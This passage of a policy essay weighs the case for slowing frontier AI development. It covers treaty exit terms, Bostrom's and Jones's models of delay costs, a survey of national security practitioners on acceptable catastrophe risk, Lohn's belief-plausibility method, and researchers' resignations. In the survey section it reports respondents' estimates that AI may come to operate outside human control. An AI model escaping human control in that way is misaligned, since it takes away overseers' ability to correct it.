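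Past treaties offer little guidance on when a slowdown should end. Finke looked at the main agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none that set out how the parties would know its purpose was fulfilled. Their provisions on ending mostly covered how a country could leave. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many other members still don't recognise the withdrawal. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

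Finke would let a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build. This is meant to let signatories stay ahead if a country outside the agreement begins to build one. But a short notice period also gives each signatory less reason to trust the others.

What happens when the parties cannot agree may matter more than any of the conditions. In Finke's version, a country that wanted to resume could refuse every proposal and wait for the five years to run out. In the draft treaty, a country that benefited from the freeze could prolong it by insisting that the danger had not passed. People who mainly fear superintelligence will prefer to risk a freeze that lasts too long, while people who mainly fear permanent controls will prefer to risk one that ends too soon.

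### Demand it now, or build the tools first

People who want the same slowdown also disagree about what to ask for today. *Pacing the Frontier* asks only for tools to verify and enforce a slowdown. Others, such as Ralston and Brakel, want a stop or immediate limits.

The case for building tools first is that a slowdown nobody can measure or verify is likely to fail, and a failed slowdown may be worse than none. Governments that would reject limits may also still accept tools. Some respondents to the national security survey, for instance, thought non-binding norms should come before formal agreements on AI weapons.

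The case for demanding limits now is that they get harder to enforce every year. The draft treaty's commentary warns that chips will spread to more places and that governments may start to build secret facilities. Better methods will also shrink the data centres that inspectors have to find. Good inspection tools could therefore arrive too late to be useful.

Boris expects slowing down now to bring a gain of 0.5 and a loss of 1.5, for a net loss of 1. If tools raised his s from 0.1 to 0.5, the slowdown would be worth 1 to him, so he should want the tools first, however long they take. Ana already expects a net benefit of 1 from slowing down now. If tools raised her s from 0.5 to 0.8, the slowdown would be worth 2.5, but only if the tools were ready before the danger arrived. She should wait for them if she thinks the chance of that is above 40%. If the tools would be ready at the start of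 2029, the chance is 80% on Erdil's timelines, so she should wait. On Kokotajlo's timelines, the chance is somewhere below 50%, and the decision is close.

She may not have to choose. The draft treaty has a staged version that starts with transparency and confidence-building between governments and works up to the full limits, as arms control usually has. The early stages would produce many of the tools the signatories asked for. The danger is that governments stop there and declare the work finished, much as Sacks did with the White House accord.

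## What delay would cost, and whose losses count

Even a slowdown that governments could enforce would bring losses, because people would wait longer for the benefits of powerful AI. In the formula, B stands for these losses. Some are strategic, since a country that slows down may lose its lead to a rival, but most arguments about B concern lives, health and income.

These arguments mix a factual question with a question of values. The factual question, which nobody can answer yet, is how large the benefits are and how much later they would come. The question of values is whose gains and losses count, and how much.

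### How large the benefits might be

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports what LEAP's panel forecast about the benefits of AI in its tenth wave, held between 16 June and 7 July 2026, again for slow and rapid AI progress by 2030. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert expects them to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. American life expectancy is now 79, and the median forecast for 2100 is 85 with slow progress and 95 with rapid.

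These forecasts compare two speeds of progress, not two starting dates, so they don't directly show how many deaths a delay would cause. If a ten-year delay meant ten more years at the slow-progress death rate, with 1.15 million extra deaths a year, it would cause roughly 11.5 million extra deaths from these three diseases alone.

The median expert expects rapid AI progress to bring growth of 5% a year in advanced economies in 2050, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. Developing economies would grow by close to 6%, about as fast as in the 2000s. Some forecasters thought AI and robots would take away the factory jobs through which poor countries have usually grown richer.

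Experts mostly expect happiness to change little by 2040, however fast AI advances. The Gallup World Poll asks people to rate their lives from 0 to 10. The world average was 5.44 in 2025, and most of the experts' median forecasts for 2040 are about 5.5 or 5.6. AI's benefits could still be valuable, because people may judge their lives against a standard that rises with their income. The same experts expect that, if progress is rapid, American chatbot users in 2030 will want an average of $1,500 to give up AI for a month, up from about $450 in 2026.

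Views differ widely around these medians. The median expert gives a one-in-ten chance that growth in advanced economies will be at least 10% in 2050. Some estimates are less cautious. *The AI Dilemma* (Houlden, 2024) cites a tentative estimate of a 30% chance that growth will exceed 30% a year for at least a decade before 2100. On health, many forecasters doubted that new treatments would make much difference soon, because people die of these diseases mainly in places with poor clinics and little money. Others thought AI might reduce that poverty.

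### Counting everyone who might ever live

In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Astronomical Waste*, a short paper about the cost of developing technology slowly. Stars are burning fuel that an advanced civilisation could use to support enormous numbers of happy lives, so every year of delay wastes a vast amount of potential. Bostrom still concluded that, if all future people count, people should put safety ahead of speed.

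The reason is that the future could be extremely long. Suppose civilisation could last a billion years, with each year about as valuable as any other. A delay of d years then loses a share d/1,000,000,000 of everything, whereas extinction loses all of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of up to

0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10 million years

On the same assumptions, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than one in a hundred million.

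The argument does not support a permanent ban, which would lose all the technology's future benefits instead of a tiny share of them. It also assumes that nothing else goes wrong during the wait. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) adds that other dangers, such as war or engineered diseases, could destroy humanity before superintelligence arrives to help prevent them. Waiting then makes sense only while each year of safety work removes more risk than these other dangers add in that year. Binder was surprised how easily an AI risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and noted that people who cared only about their own survival should accept a higher risk.

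### Counting only people now alive

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) evaluates when to develop superintelligence from a person-affecting view, which here means that only the interests of people who already exist count. About 170,000 people die every day, so both developing superintelligence and delaying it are dangerous for them. Bostrom compares developing it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal.

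Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. With superintelligence, medicine would hold everybody's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the choice is to build it now or never, and building it kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%.

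This figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%. LEAP's median expert expects life expectancy to be ten years higher under rapid progress than under slow progress. Using 50 years instead of 1,400 in the same calculation gives a limit of 20%. The difference between 20% and 97% comes from different expectations about medicine rather than different moral views.

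Most of the paper concerns a choice that governments are more likely to face, which is how long to wait. Waiting lets safety research reduce the risk, but some people die in the meantime. If the risk starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r, the life expectancy from launching after t years is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) · (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400). The first term is the years a person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400 years. The best waiting time is

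t* = (1/r) · ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if this is negative. Some results:

| Risk at the start | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Wait 7 months |
| 20% | Launch at once | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch at once | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| 80% | Wait 14.3 years | Wait 13.8 years | Wait 4.6 years |

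In the middle column, a year's wait at a risk of 20% removes about two percentage points of risk. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and 80% of them would otherwise have lived to enjoy a successful launch, so waiting also loses two points. Below a risk of about 19%, waiting loses more lives than it saves. Waiting achieves too little if safety research is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast.

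Bostrom then makes the model more realistic. If people discount the future by 3% a year, the wait at 20% risk and 10% progress grows from 8 months to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the wait disappears. In the fullest versions, safety research speeds up once the dangerous system exists and people can study it, then slows down again. The best plan is then often to reach AGI quickly and pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". People who would save a slowdown until AI can do safety research give much the same advice, based on the same guess about when that research is most productive.

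The simplifying assumption of a constant 2.5% annual death rate gives the right average lifespan but greatly overstates how many people will die soon. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is only roughly 0.8% of the world's population because most people are not yet old. With a death rate of 0.8%, the risk below which launching at once is best falls from 19% to about 6%, and the best wait at 20% risk rises from eight months to about a decade. So even someone who counts only existing people may have good reason to support quite a long delay, if safety research really does cut the risk by 10% a year.

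Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any policy, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire. Some readers have drawn policy conclusions from it anyway. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, headed a summary of it "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it" (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*), though he also mentions that a pause might make sense near the end.

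### The same forecasts, opposite verdicts

Dora and Emil agree on every forecast. If companies build superintelligence now, there is a 10% chance that it kills everyone. If they wait ten years, safety research will cut that to 5%. The delay will certainly hold and add no new danger. About 600 million of the 8 billion people now alive will die during it. Anyone who lives to see a successful launch will live for centuries, and 100 billion more people will be born afterwards, roughly as many as have lived so far.

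Emil counts only people who are already alive. Dora counts future people as well, and counts them equally.

| Expected number who benefit | Build now | Wait ten years |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 90% of 8 billion = 7.20 billion | 95% of 7.4 billion = 7.03 billion |
| Future people | 90% of 100 billion = 90 billion | 95% of 100 billion = 95 billion |
| Emil's total | 7.20 billion | 7.03 billion |
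| Dora's total | 97.20 billion | 102.03 billion |

Emil should oppose the delay and Dora should support it. Like Ana and Clara, they disagree only about values.

But Emil's margin is narrow. The delay means losing 170 million people, but it gives each future person an extra 5% chance of existing, so he would change sides if he counted more than 3.4 billion future people. At present birth rates, that many will be born in about 26 years, so he would agree with Dora even if he counted no one born after his grandchildren's generation.

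A factual discovery could also change Emil's mind. Suppose he and Dora learn that superintelligence would add ten years to the average life instead of centuries, so that people have 50 years left rather than 40. An immediate 10% risk of catastrophe would then shorten lives by an average of 5 years. A 5% risk ten years later, when people have about 40 years left, would shorten them by 2. Waiting therefore saves about 3 years per person. The 7.5% who die during the delay would miss ten years each, which is only 0.75 years when averaged over everyone. Emil should now want to wait too, although his values haven't changed.

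Dora could also change sides for a factual reason. If the other dangers that superintelligence would have prevented had more than about a 0.5% chance each year of wiping out humanity, then over a ten-year delay they would cancel the five percentage points of risk that the delay removes.

### Should future people count?

Bostrom posted the 2026 paper on LessWrong, a forum that many AI safety researchers read, and most of the objections there were about the people it leaves out. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, pointed out that any earlier generation could have used the same reasoning to gamble humanity's existence on a slim hope of immortality. He also argued that most politicians would call it a catastrophe if everyone in the world became infertile but lived happily until they died, which is hard to explain if only the welfare of existing people counts.

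The researcher Jan Kulveit objected that the paper leaves out much of what existing people want. Many want their children to have good lives and the world not to end. Even a person-affecting view should arguably count these preferences, because people now alive hold them.

Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view may be one part of a reasonable position, though he was not claiming that it is correct. He also thought it was closer to how governments behave than a view that counts all possible people equally. Governments spend much more on present citizens than on distant generations, and leave those generations with large debts.

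Surveys don't settle the matter either. One commenter cited *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), in which Schubert, Caviola and Faber asked people to compare a disaster that kills nearly everyone with one that kills everyone. Most people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked simply, but more did when asked to think about the long-term consequences. Even if the answers had been consistent, they wouldn't show what people ought to value.

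Most people probably fall somewhere between Emil and Dora, and even a little concern for the future can make a much longer delay worthwhile. Another reader reran Bostrom's model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for later generations. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best delay before launch grows from 8 months to 11 years. These people still expect to live 1,008 years, down from 1,120, and the risk at launch drops from about 19% to 6%.

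### What extra income is worth

The benefits Bostrom counts are mostly longer lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction would be worth taking for higher living standards. He starts from how Americans trade money against small risks of death. Their choices imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or about six times average consumption of $40,000.

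The answer depends on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. Economists describe this with a number, γ (gamma). When someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar falls to half its former value to them if γ is 1, a quarter if it is 2, and an eighth if it is 3. The satisfaction from a year with consumption c is

u(c) = ū + ln c if γ = 1

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ) if γ > 1

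where ū is a constant that Jones sets so that a year of life today is worth six years' consumption. If γ is 1, satisfaction keeps rising for ever, though more and more slowly. If γ is above 1, it can never exceed ū, even with infinite wealth.

In Jones's simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. The value of a year of life, v, is measured in years of consumption. Running the AI for another year brings a gain of 10% and an expected loss of 1% × v, so it is worth doing until v reaches 10. As people get richer, v rises from today's 6, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money.

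With γ at 1, v is 6 + ln c, where c is consumption relative to today's. It reaches 10 when consumption is e⁴ (about 55) times today's level. That takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33%. With γ at 2, v is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is 57% higher than today. People should then stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. With γ at 3, the total risk is 2%. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, people should not start in any of these cases, because 2% × 6 is 12%, which is already more than 10%.

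Jones's second model has a single risk at the start, and people decide once whether to take it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The highest risk worth taking is:

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite income at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
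| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Once γ is 2 or more, extra wealth loses value so quickly that even infinite wealth justifies little more risk than fast growth does. Longer life does not lose its value in the same way, and it is the same kind of good that extinction takes away. In slides from November 2025, Jones (2025) writes, "Each person dies from cancer or dies from A.I."

Jones chose his figures for illustration, and LEAP's forecasts are much more modest. If AI raised growth from 2% to 5% and life expectancy from 85 to 95, the same model would give limits of about 23% with logarithmic utility, 9% with γ at 2 and 7% with γ at 3. These limits are probably too high, because the calculation treats the gains as immediate, while the forecasts are for 2050 and 2100.

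The value of γ is partly a factual question, because people's choices about money and danger are evidence of it. The forecast that life satisfaction will stay flat while economies boom fits a high γ better than a low one. But a government also has to decide how much a dollar for a poor person should count compared with a dollar for a rich one, and it can't decide that from evidence about how individuals spend their own money.

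When Jones gives more weight to the future, as people like Dora would, the acceptable risk in the model falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI brings infinite income but doesn't lengthen lives (with γ at 2). If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%. Jones explains that every later generation would also live longer, so never building AI would harm them all.

This seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste* because Jones's model considers only a choice between AI now and no AI ever. Building it later and more safely would give future generations nearly all the benefits at less risk. Counting future people is therefore a strong reason for a delay that makes AI safer, and can be a strong reason against giving AI up for good. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be best if the risk can be reduced. He also notes that the model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the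 certain death of 10% of the population, which many people would dispute.

### Benefits without the riskiest systems

People lose less from a delay if safer kinds of AI can provide the same benefits. Ralston made this argument using AlphaFold as an example, and a reader of Bostrom's paper said the choice between superintelligence and no progress was a false dichotomy.

LEAP's forecasts partly support it. The median expert expects American life expectancy to rise by 16 years by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, and by six years if it is slow. Slow progress would also bring about 40% of the fall in deaths from the three diseases that is expected with rapid progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and some of these gains would probably come without AI.

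Better medicine would also reduce how much people lose by waiting for AGI. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment, foreseeable within five years, that cuts the rate of age-related decline by 90%. Existing people would then lose no more from a 50-year wait than they would now from a wait of less than ten years. Bostrom doubts that AI short of AGI will reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then worldwide distribution. That is a fair point about the next few years. Critics on LessWrong also made a fair complaint that the paper works through dozens of assumptions about safety research but never estimates how likely such a treatment is.

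The objection is strongest against someone who expects benefits of the size LEAP forecasts. It is weaker against someone who expects people to live 1,400 years, because nobody knows whether specialised tools could defeat ageing, though that person also has to show that superintelligence could.

### The old, the sick and the poor

The average loss from a delay hides differences between young and old people. In Bostrom's model, a healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that superintelligence would give everyone, so they lose nothing by waiting a year. An 80-year-old in a rich country has about a 5% chance of dying within the year. If safety research cuts the risk from superintelligence by 10% a year, then by the same formula the 80-year-old should favour an immediate launch at any risk below about 32%.

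Many philosophers think governments should give extra weight to people who are worse off. If they are right, that is an argument for hurrying. One could reply that someone who has reached 70 has already had a full life, so the young have more to lose. Bostrom rejects this, because extra years are less attractive in old age mostly due to illness and loneliness, and superintelligence might cure the illness. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

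Old people don't always want whatever would give them the longest life. Many care more about their grandchildren than about living longer, though Bostrom points out that young people also care about their parents. At 58, the mathematician Olle Häggström has more to lose from a delay than most people, but he still finds the case for speeding up "abhorrent" (Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*).

The evidence on how delay would affect the poor is mixed. Jones argues that they have more reason to take the risk, because extra income is worth more to them. But LEAP's experts expect rapid progress to raise growth mainly in rich countries, so the poor could face the same risk of extinction for a smaller share of the economic gains. They would gain more from the fall in infectious disease. Forecasters blamed many deaths from infectious disease on poverty and weak health systems, which governments can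 address now. A government that delayed AI could offset part of the loss by paying for treatments that already exist.

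## How much risk is acceptable, and who may decide

Jones's model of a one-off gamble on AI gives limits on acceptable risk from 2% to 93%, depending on its assumptions. Few people arrive at their own limit by solving a model. Most surveys ask respondents how likely a catastrophe is, but not how much risk they would accept. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' survey of American national security practitioners asked the same people both questions.

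### What the practitioners answered

*What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, which sent 350 invitations through professional networks and asked respondents to suggest others. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 111 people worked through more than 70 questions, for which the institute offered them $150 each. Of these, 87% had worked for the US government, including former under secretaries and retired generals. The institute used a convenience sample, surveying people it could reach instead of drawing names at random. The Future of Life Institute supported the project, and the respondents probably worry about AI more than the average official does, although, as Mauro points out, they all answered before the break-in at Hugging Face became public.

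In the survey described in the Institute for Security and Technology's press release *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), about 26% of respondents put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050 at 10% or more, and 40% put it at 5% or more. A majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%.

Their estimates for loss of control were much higher. The median respondent saw a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. Many of them evidently think people could lose control of AI without millions dying. The institute has described this result carelessly. In its press release, it mistook the median estimate for a share of people and wrote that 33% of respondents expected the scenario. At the launch, the lead author called respondents "very confident"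 that it would happen, although half of them gave it a chance of one in three or less.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues then asked for the highest risk of catastrophe society should tolerate to gain the economic and strategic advantages of leading the world in AI. The second row of the table shows what remains after subtracting the published figures.

| Highest acceptable risk | Share of respondents |
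|---|---|
| Below 1% | 35% |
| 1% to under 5% | about 15% |
| 5% to under 20% | 14% |
| 20% or more | 12% |
| Too uncertain to say | 24% |

Some of this spread may come from the definition, because "more than 10 million" deaths covers everything from a pandemic like Covid to human extinction. The World Health Organization estimates that Covid caused about 15 million deaths in its first two years. Someone who pictured another Covid could reasonably set a higher limit than someone who pictured extinction.

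### Comparing each person's estimate with their own limit

The survey's most widely quoted result is that 61% of respondents put the risk at or above their own limit. It covers only the 56 people who gave a definite answer to both questions:

- 25 people (45%) chose a higher range for the risk than for their limit.
- 9 people (16%) chose the same range for both.
- 22 people (39%) chose a lower range for the risk than for their limit.

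The 61% is therefore 34 people, or 31% of everyone who took part. The press release doesn't mention this, and the report's foreword refers to "a verdict this community has already reached", which is far too strong. Some of the report's headings also say that most respondents put the risk above their limit, but the answers don't establish that even for the 56, because they were given as ranges. Someone who chose 1% to 5% for both the risk and the limit might think the risk is 4% and the limit 2%, or the reverse. The share of the 56 who put the risk strictly above their own limit could be anything from 45% to 61%.

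Even so, asking people for both their risk estimate and their limit can reveal disagreements that the estimate alone would not. Suppose two officials both put the risk at 3%, but one has a limit of 1% and the other a limit of 10%. They will disagree about whether the present course is acceptable, and new evidence about AI will bring them together only if it moves both their estimates below 1% or above 10%.

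Someone can also think the risk is too high and still oppose a halt. The survey's risk estimate covers a catastrophe caused by anyone, while its limit concerns the risk society should accept for the sake of AI leadership. When respondents ranked the threats from AI to US national security, 72% put misuse by adversaries in their top three. Someone who expects a hostile state or a terrorist group to cause the catastrophe could find the risk intolerable and conclude that America should move faster. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 similarly states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

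The respondents' views on policy fit this. Only 12%, about 13 people, wanted to "strongly prioritize safety" over speed. Even if all 13 were among the 25 who put the risk above their limit, about half of those 25 wanted something milder. Many would rather change what companies build. When asked which of four kinds of AI to prioritise, only 10% chose systems that are both highly autonomous and general-purpose, which is roughly what the frontier companies are working towards.

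### Where the limits come from

Someone who weighs expected gains against expected losses doesn't have a fixed limit on acceptable risk. The risk they will accept rises with the benefits and falls if a safer way to get them appears.

How much risk is acceptable also depends on what other developers would do. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he writes that the benefits do not currently justify the risk of developing superintelligence, whoever does it. The only viable justification he sees is that another developer might do it anyway. On that reasoning, a company could accept a risk that it would reject if no one else could build such a system.

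A precautionary approach starts from the danger rather than from weighing risks against benefits. Fortune (2026) reported that in September the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged countries to put "cast-iron guarantees" around AI's safety before it was too late. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for prohibiting superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably.

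The best argument for precaution is that extinction is permanent, whereas governments can end a delay. But a precautionary rule is clear only if one of the options is safe. The Pentagon's strategy is also precautionary, since it guards against falling behind. Someone who thinks a slowdown would add almost no danger can apply the rule easily, but someone like Boris, who thinks a failed slowdown would be dangerous, still has to weigh one risk against the other.

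A third approach comes from regulators of other dangerous industries, who have had to set numerical limits on risk. In 2001 Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, set the highest tolerable risk of death at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who bear a risk for society's benefit. It also proposed treating a major industrial site as intolerable if the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

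A 1% chance of catastrophe between now and 2050 is roughly 1 in 2,400 a year. An American official with a limit of 1% would therefore accept an event that kills 10 million people at about twice the frequency that the British regulator would accept for an event that kills 50. If the catastrophe were extinction, a 1% risk would expose every person on Earth to about four times the British limit for the public. A 10% chance of extinction within a decade, which some Anthropic staff consider realistic, is about a hundred times that limit.

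These comparisons make the AI limits look very lax, but they have weaknesses. Engineers can estimate a chemical plant's risk from accident records and tests of its parts, while an AI regulator would first have to decide whose guess to use. Closing a plant also removes the danger it poses, but closing one AI company might not if its rivals carried on.

The survey's foreword recalls a closer precedent from 1942, when the physicist Arthur Compton had to consider whether the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. The novelist Pearl Buck later reported that he would have stopped the project if the odds had been worse than about three in a million. The survey's lowest range, "below 1%", would include both Compton and someone who accepts a risk 3,000 times as high.

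### Consent

Another objection to the present course is that the people exposed to the risk haven't consented to it, however small it is. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery, but a surgeon asks the patient first. A patient may accept a 10% chance of dying in surgery, but a surgeon who operated on a stranger without asking would do wrong even if the risk were 1%. Carlsmith thinks private companies should never be able to "impose this kind of risk on every living human". Someone who agrees could object to a company taking a 1% risk on its own authority, yet accept a larger risk that the public had knowingly approved.

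Nobody can ask eight billion people for their consent, and a rule that required everyone's agreement would let any one person block any decision. It would also block a slowdown, because people who might die waiting for new cures haven't agreed to wait. In practice, consent has to mean a decision by some body with a right to speak for those at risk, and it is hard to say which body that is. The US Congress answers to the voters of a country with about 4% of the world's population. A treaty would represent more people, but some of the governments that signed it would not be democratic.

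Carlsmith had not signed the Statement on Superintelligence when he wrote, mainly because he wanted to work out what "public buy-in" should require beyond ordinary democratic decisions. He does support the right kind of global prohibition.

Leaving the decision to security officials would not settle how much risk is acceptable, because their limits range from below 1% to 20% or more. The choice of official could therefore determine the answer. A fair procedure could also approve a large risk. If an elected parliament accepted a 20% chance of catastrophe, people who object mainly to the size of the risk would still object.

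Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggest partly avoiding the argument over numbers by agreeing to ban certain actions regardless of the probability of harm. Most of their respondents would, for example, ban AI from carrying out cyber operations autonomously (67%) or from killing without human authorisation (56%). Such bans are easier to agree on than a probability, but they don't settle whether a company may train a more powerful model.

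### Who has to prove what

A limit on risk is of little use until somebody decides who has to show that the risk is above or below it. This matters most when people know very little, and a single probability doesn't show how much they know. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology therefore proposes, in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), reporting the evidence for and against a catastrophe separately.

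Lohn's example is a die with only three of its six sides visible. One has a star and two are blank. Three different numbers describe the chance of rolling a star:

- Belief is the share of sides that certainly have a star, which is 1/6.
- Plausibility is the share that could have one, which is 4/6.
- Probability, estimated from the visible sides alone, is 1/3.

For AI, Lohn would ask each expert how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen (C) and how strong it is that one will not (N). The remainder is ignorance (I), so the three add up to 1. Belief is C, Plausibility is 1 − N, and probability is C/(C + N).

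Suppose Farah and George advise a government, and both say there is a 10% chance of catastrophe. Farah thinks the subject is well understood, while George thinks people have only a tenth of the information they need.

| | C | N | I | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| George | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 10% | 1% | 91% |

Suppose the government's limit is 5%. If the people who want restrictions have to prove that AI is too dangerous, the relevant number is Belief. Farah's 10% is above the limit and George's 1% is below it, so only George's advice would let development continue. If developers have to prove that AI is safe enough, the relevant number is Plausibility, which is above the limit for both advisers, so George would now advise against letting development continue and Farah's advice would stay the same.

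Safety tests could narrow the gap, but a strict burden on developers is very hard to meet. If tests raised George's N, the evidence against a catastrophe, from 0.09 to 0.69, his probability would fall to 1.4%, well under the limit, but his Plausibility would still be 31%. Lowering his Plausibility to 5% would require an N of 0.95. That requirement probably amounts to a ban while the science is this immature.

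Lohn applies the method to the 2023 debate between sceptics and concerned participants, whose median estimates at the start were 0.1% and 25%. The two groups could in principle have had the same Belief in a catastrophe, 0.0005. The whole 250-fold gap would then come from N, the evidence against a catastrophe, which would be 0.4995 for the sceptics and 0.0015 for the concerned group. Lohn doubts this happened, because the concerned group also gave positive reasons for expecting disaster. But nobody asked the participants in these terms, so this can't be checked.

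The method has a serious problem combining experts' estimates. If two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe and count the remaining 85% and 80% as evidence against it, multiplying their figures gives 0.03 for agreement that it will happen, 0.68 for agreement that it won't, and 0.29 for contradiction. One standard method, Dempster's rule, discards the contradiction and rescales the rest, which gives a Belief and a Plausibility of about 4%. Another, Yager's rule, counts the contradiction as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. If the experts had instead counted the remainder as ignorance, Belief would be 32% and Plausibility 100%.

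Lohn acknowledges that such varied results are an important shortcoming, and that experts would still be guessing. The two extra questions still seem worth asking, because they take almost no effort and a minister who hears "10%" from both Farah and George should know that only Farah claims to understand the subject.

### The researcher who left and the colleagues who stayed

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He stayed at Anthropic,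 as did Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there and wrote that AI could cause human extinction within the next few years.

Coxon gave no figure of his own, but nothing suggests that he left because his estimate of the risk was different. According to CTech's *Gambling with our lives*, he thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake. He wrote that people at Anthropic had, but felt they had to get there first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. Coxon called this a gamble that should not be "launched from a private company's Slack", its internal chat system. He thought companies should be extraordinarily confident that there is no better way before they rush to solve alignment in the middle of a race, and that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

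In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected competitive pressure to make companies cut corners later.

Marks stays because he hopes his research will make extinction less likely. He also signed *Pacing the Frontier* and says many of his colleagues desperately want to slow down. Coxon did pretraining research, which makes models more capable, while Marks and Hubinger work on making them safe, so all three could consistently believe that safety researchers should stay and pretraining researchers should leave.

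Carlsmith gives a fuller defence of working at Anthropic, which he joined in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models. He argues that a careful company at the frontier can do things outsiders can't, such as showing competitors how to test for danger, publishing credible evidence of danger, and supporting regulation it would have to obey. He thinks this outweighs the harm Anthropic does by intensifying the race, though he is less sure than he would like to be.

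Whether a careful company lowers the risk of catastrophe by competing to build superintelligence depends partly on how much the added competition makes everyone hurry. Suppose that without the careful company, a careless one would build superintelligence first and run a 12% risk of catastrophe. The careful company would run a 6% risk, and it has a one-in-three chance of being first if it competes. By competing, it lowers the total risk to 10% (1/3 × 6% + 2/3 × 12%). But if the extra pressure raised each company's risk by a fifth, to 7.2% and 14.4%, the total would be back at 12%.

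Anthropic's critics think its effect on the race has been much larger than that, and that its safety research hasn't made up for the time lost as a result. This factual dispute is hard to settle because nobody can observe a world in which Anthropic was never founded. Any company that considers itself more careful than its rivals can also use Anthropic's argument for taking part in the race. If several companies believe it, they will all race, and most of them will be wrong about being the most careful.

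Even if the argument is right and Anthropic makes the total risk smaller, that doesn't make the risk acceptable. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but also that a wiser world would not allow it or anyone else to build superintelligence with today's knowledge. Coxon could agree with all of this and still refuse to take part. They would then disagree about whether a person may help impose a risk that nobody should be imposing, if helping makes it smaller.

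Money makes it harder for outsiders to trust either the companies or their staff on this. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Coxon left Anthropic two months before he would have received his first shares in the company, though he still owns some in OpenAI. Carlsmith planned to accept Anthropic shares, partly to give money away, and admits that they create a conflict of interest. Anyone who holds them stands to lose a great deal if the company decides the risk is too high and drops out of AI development.

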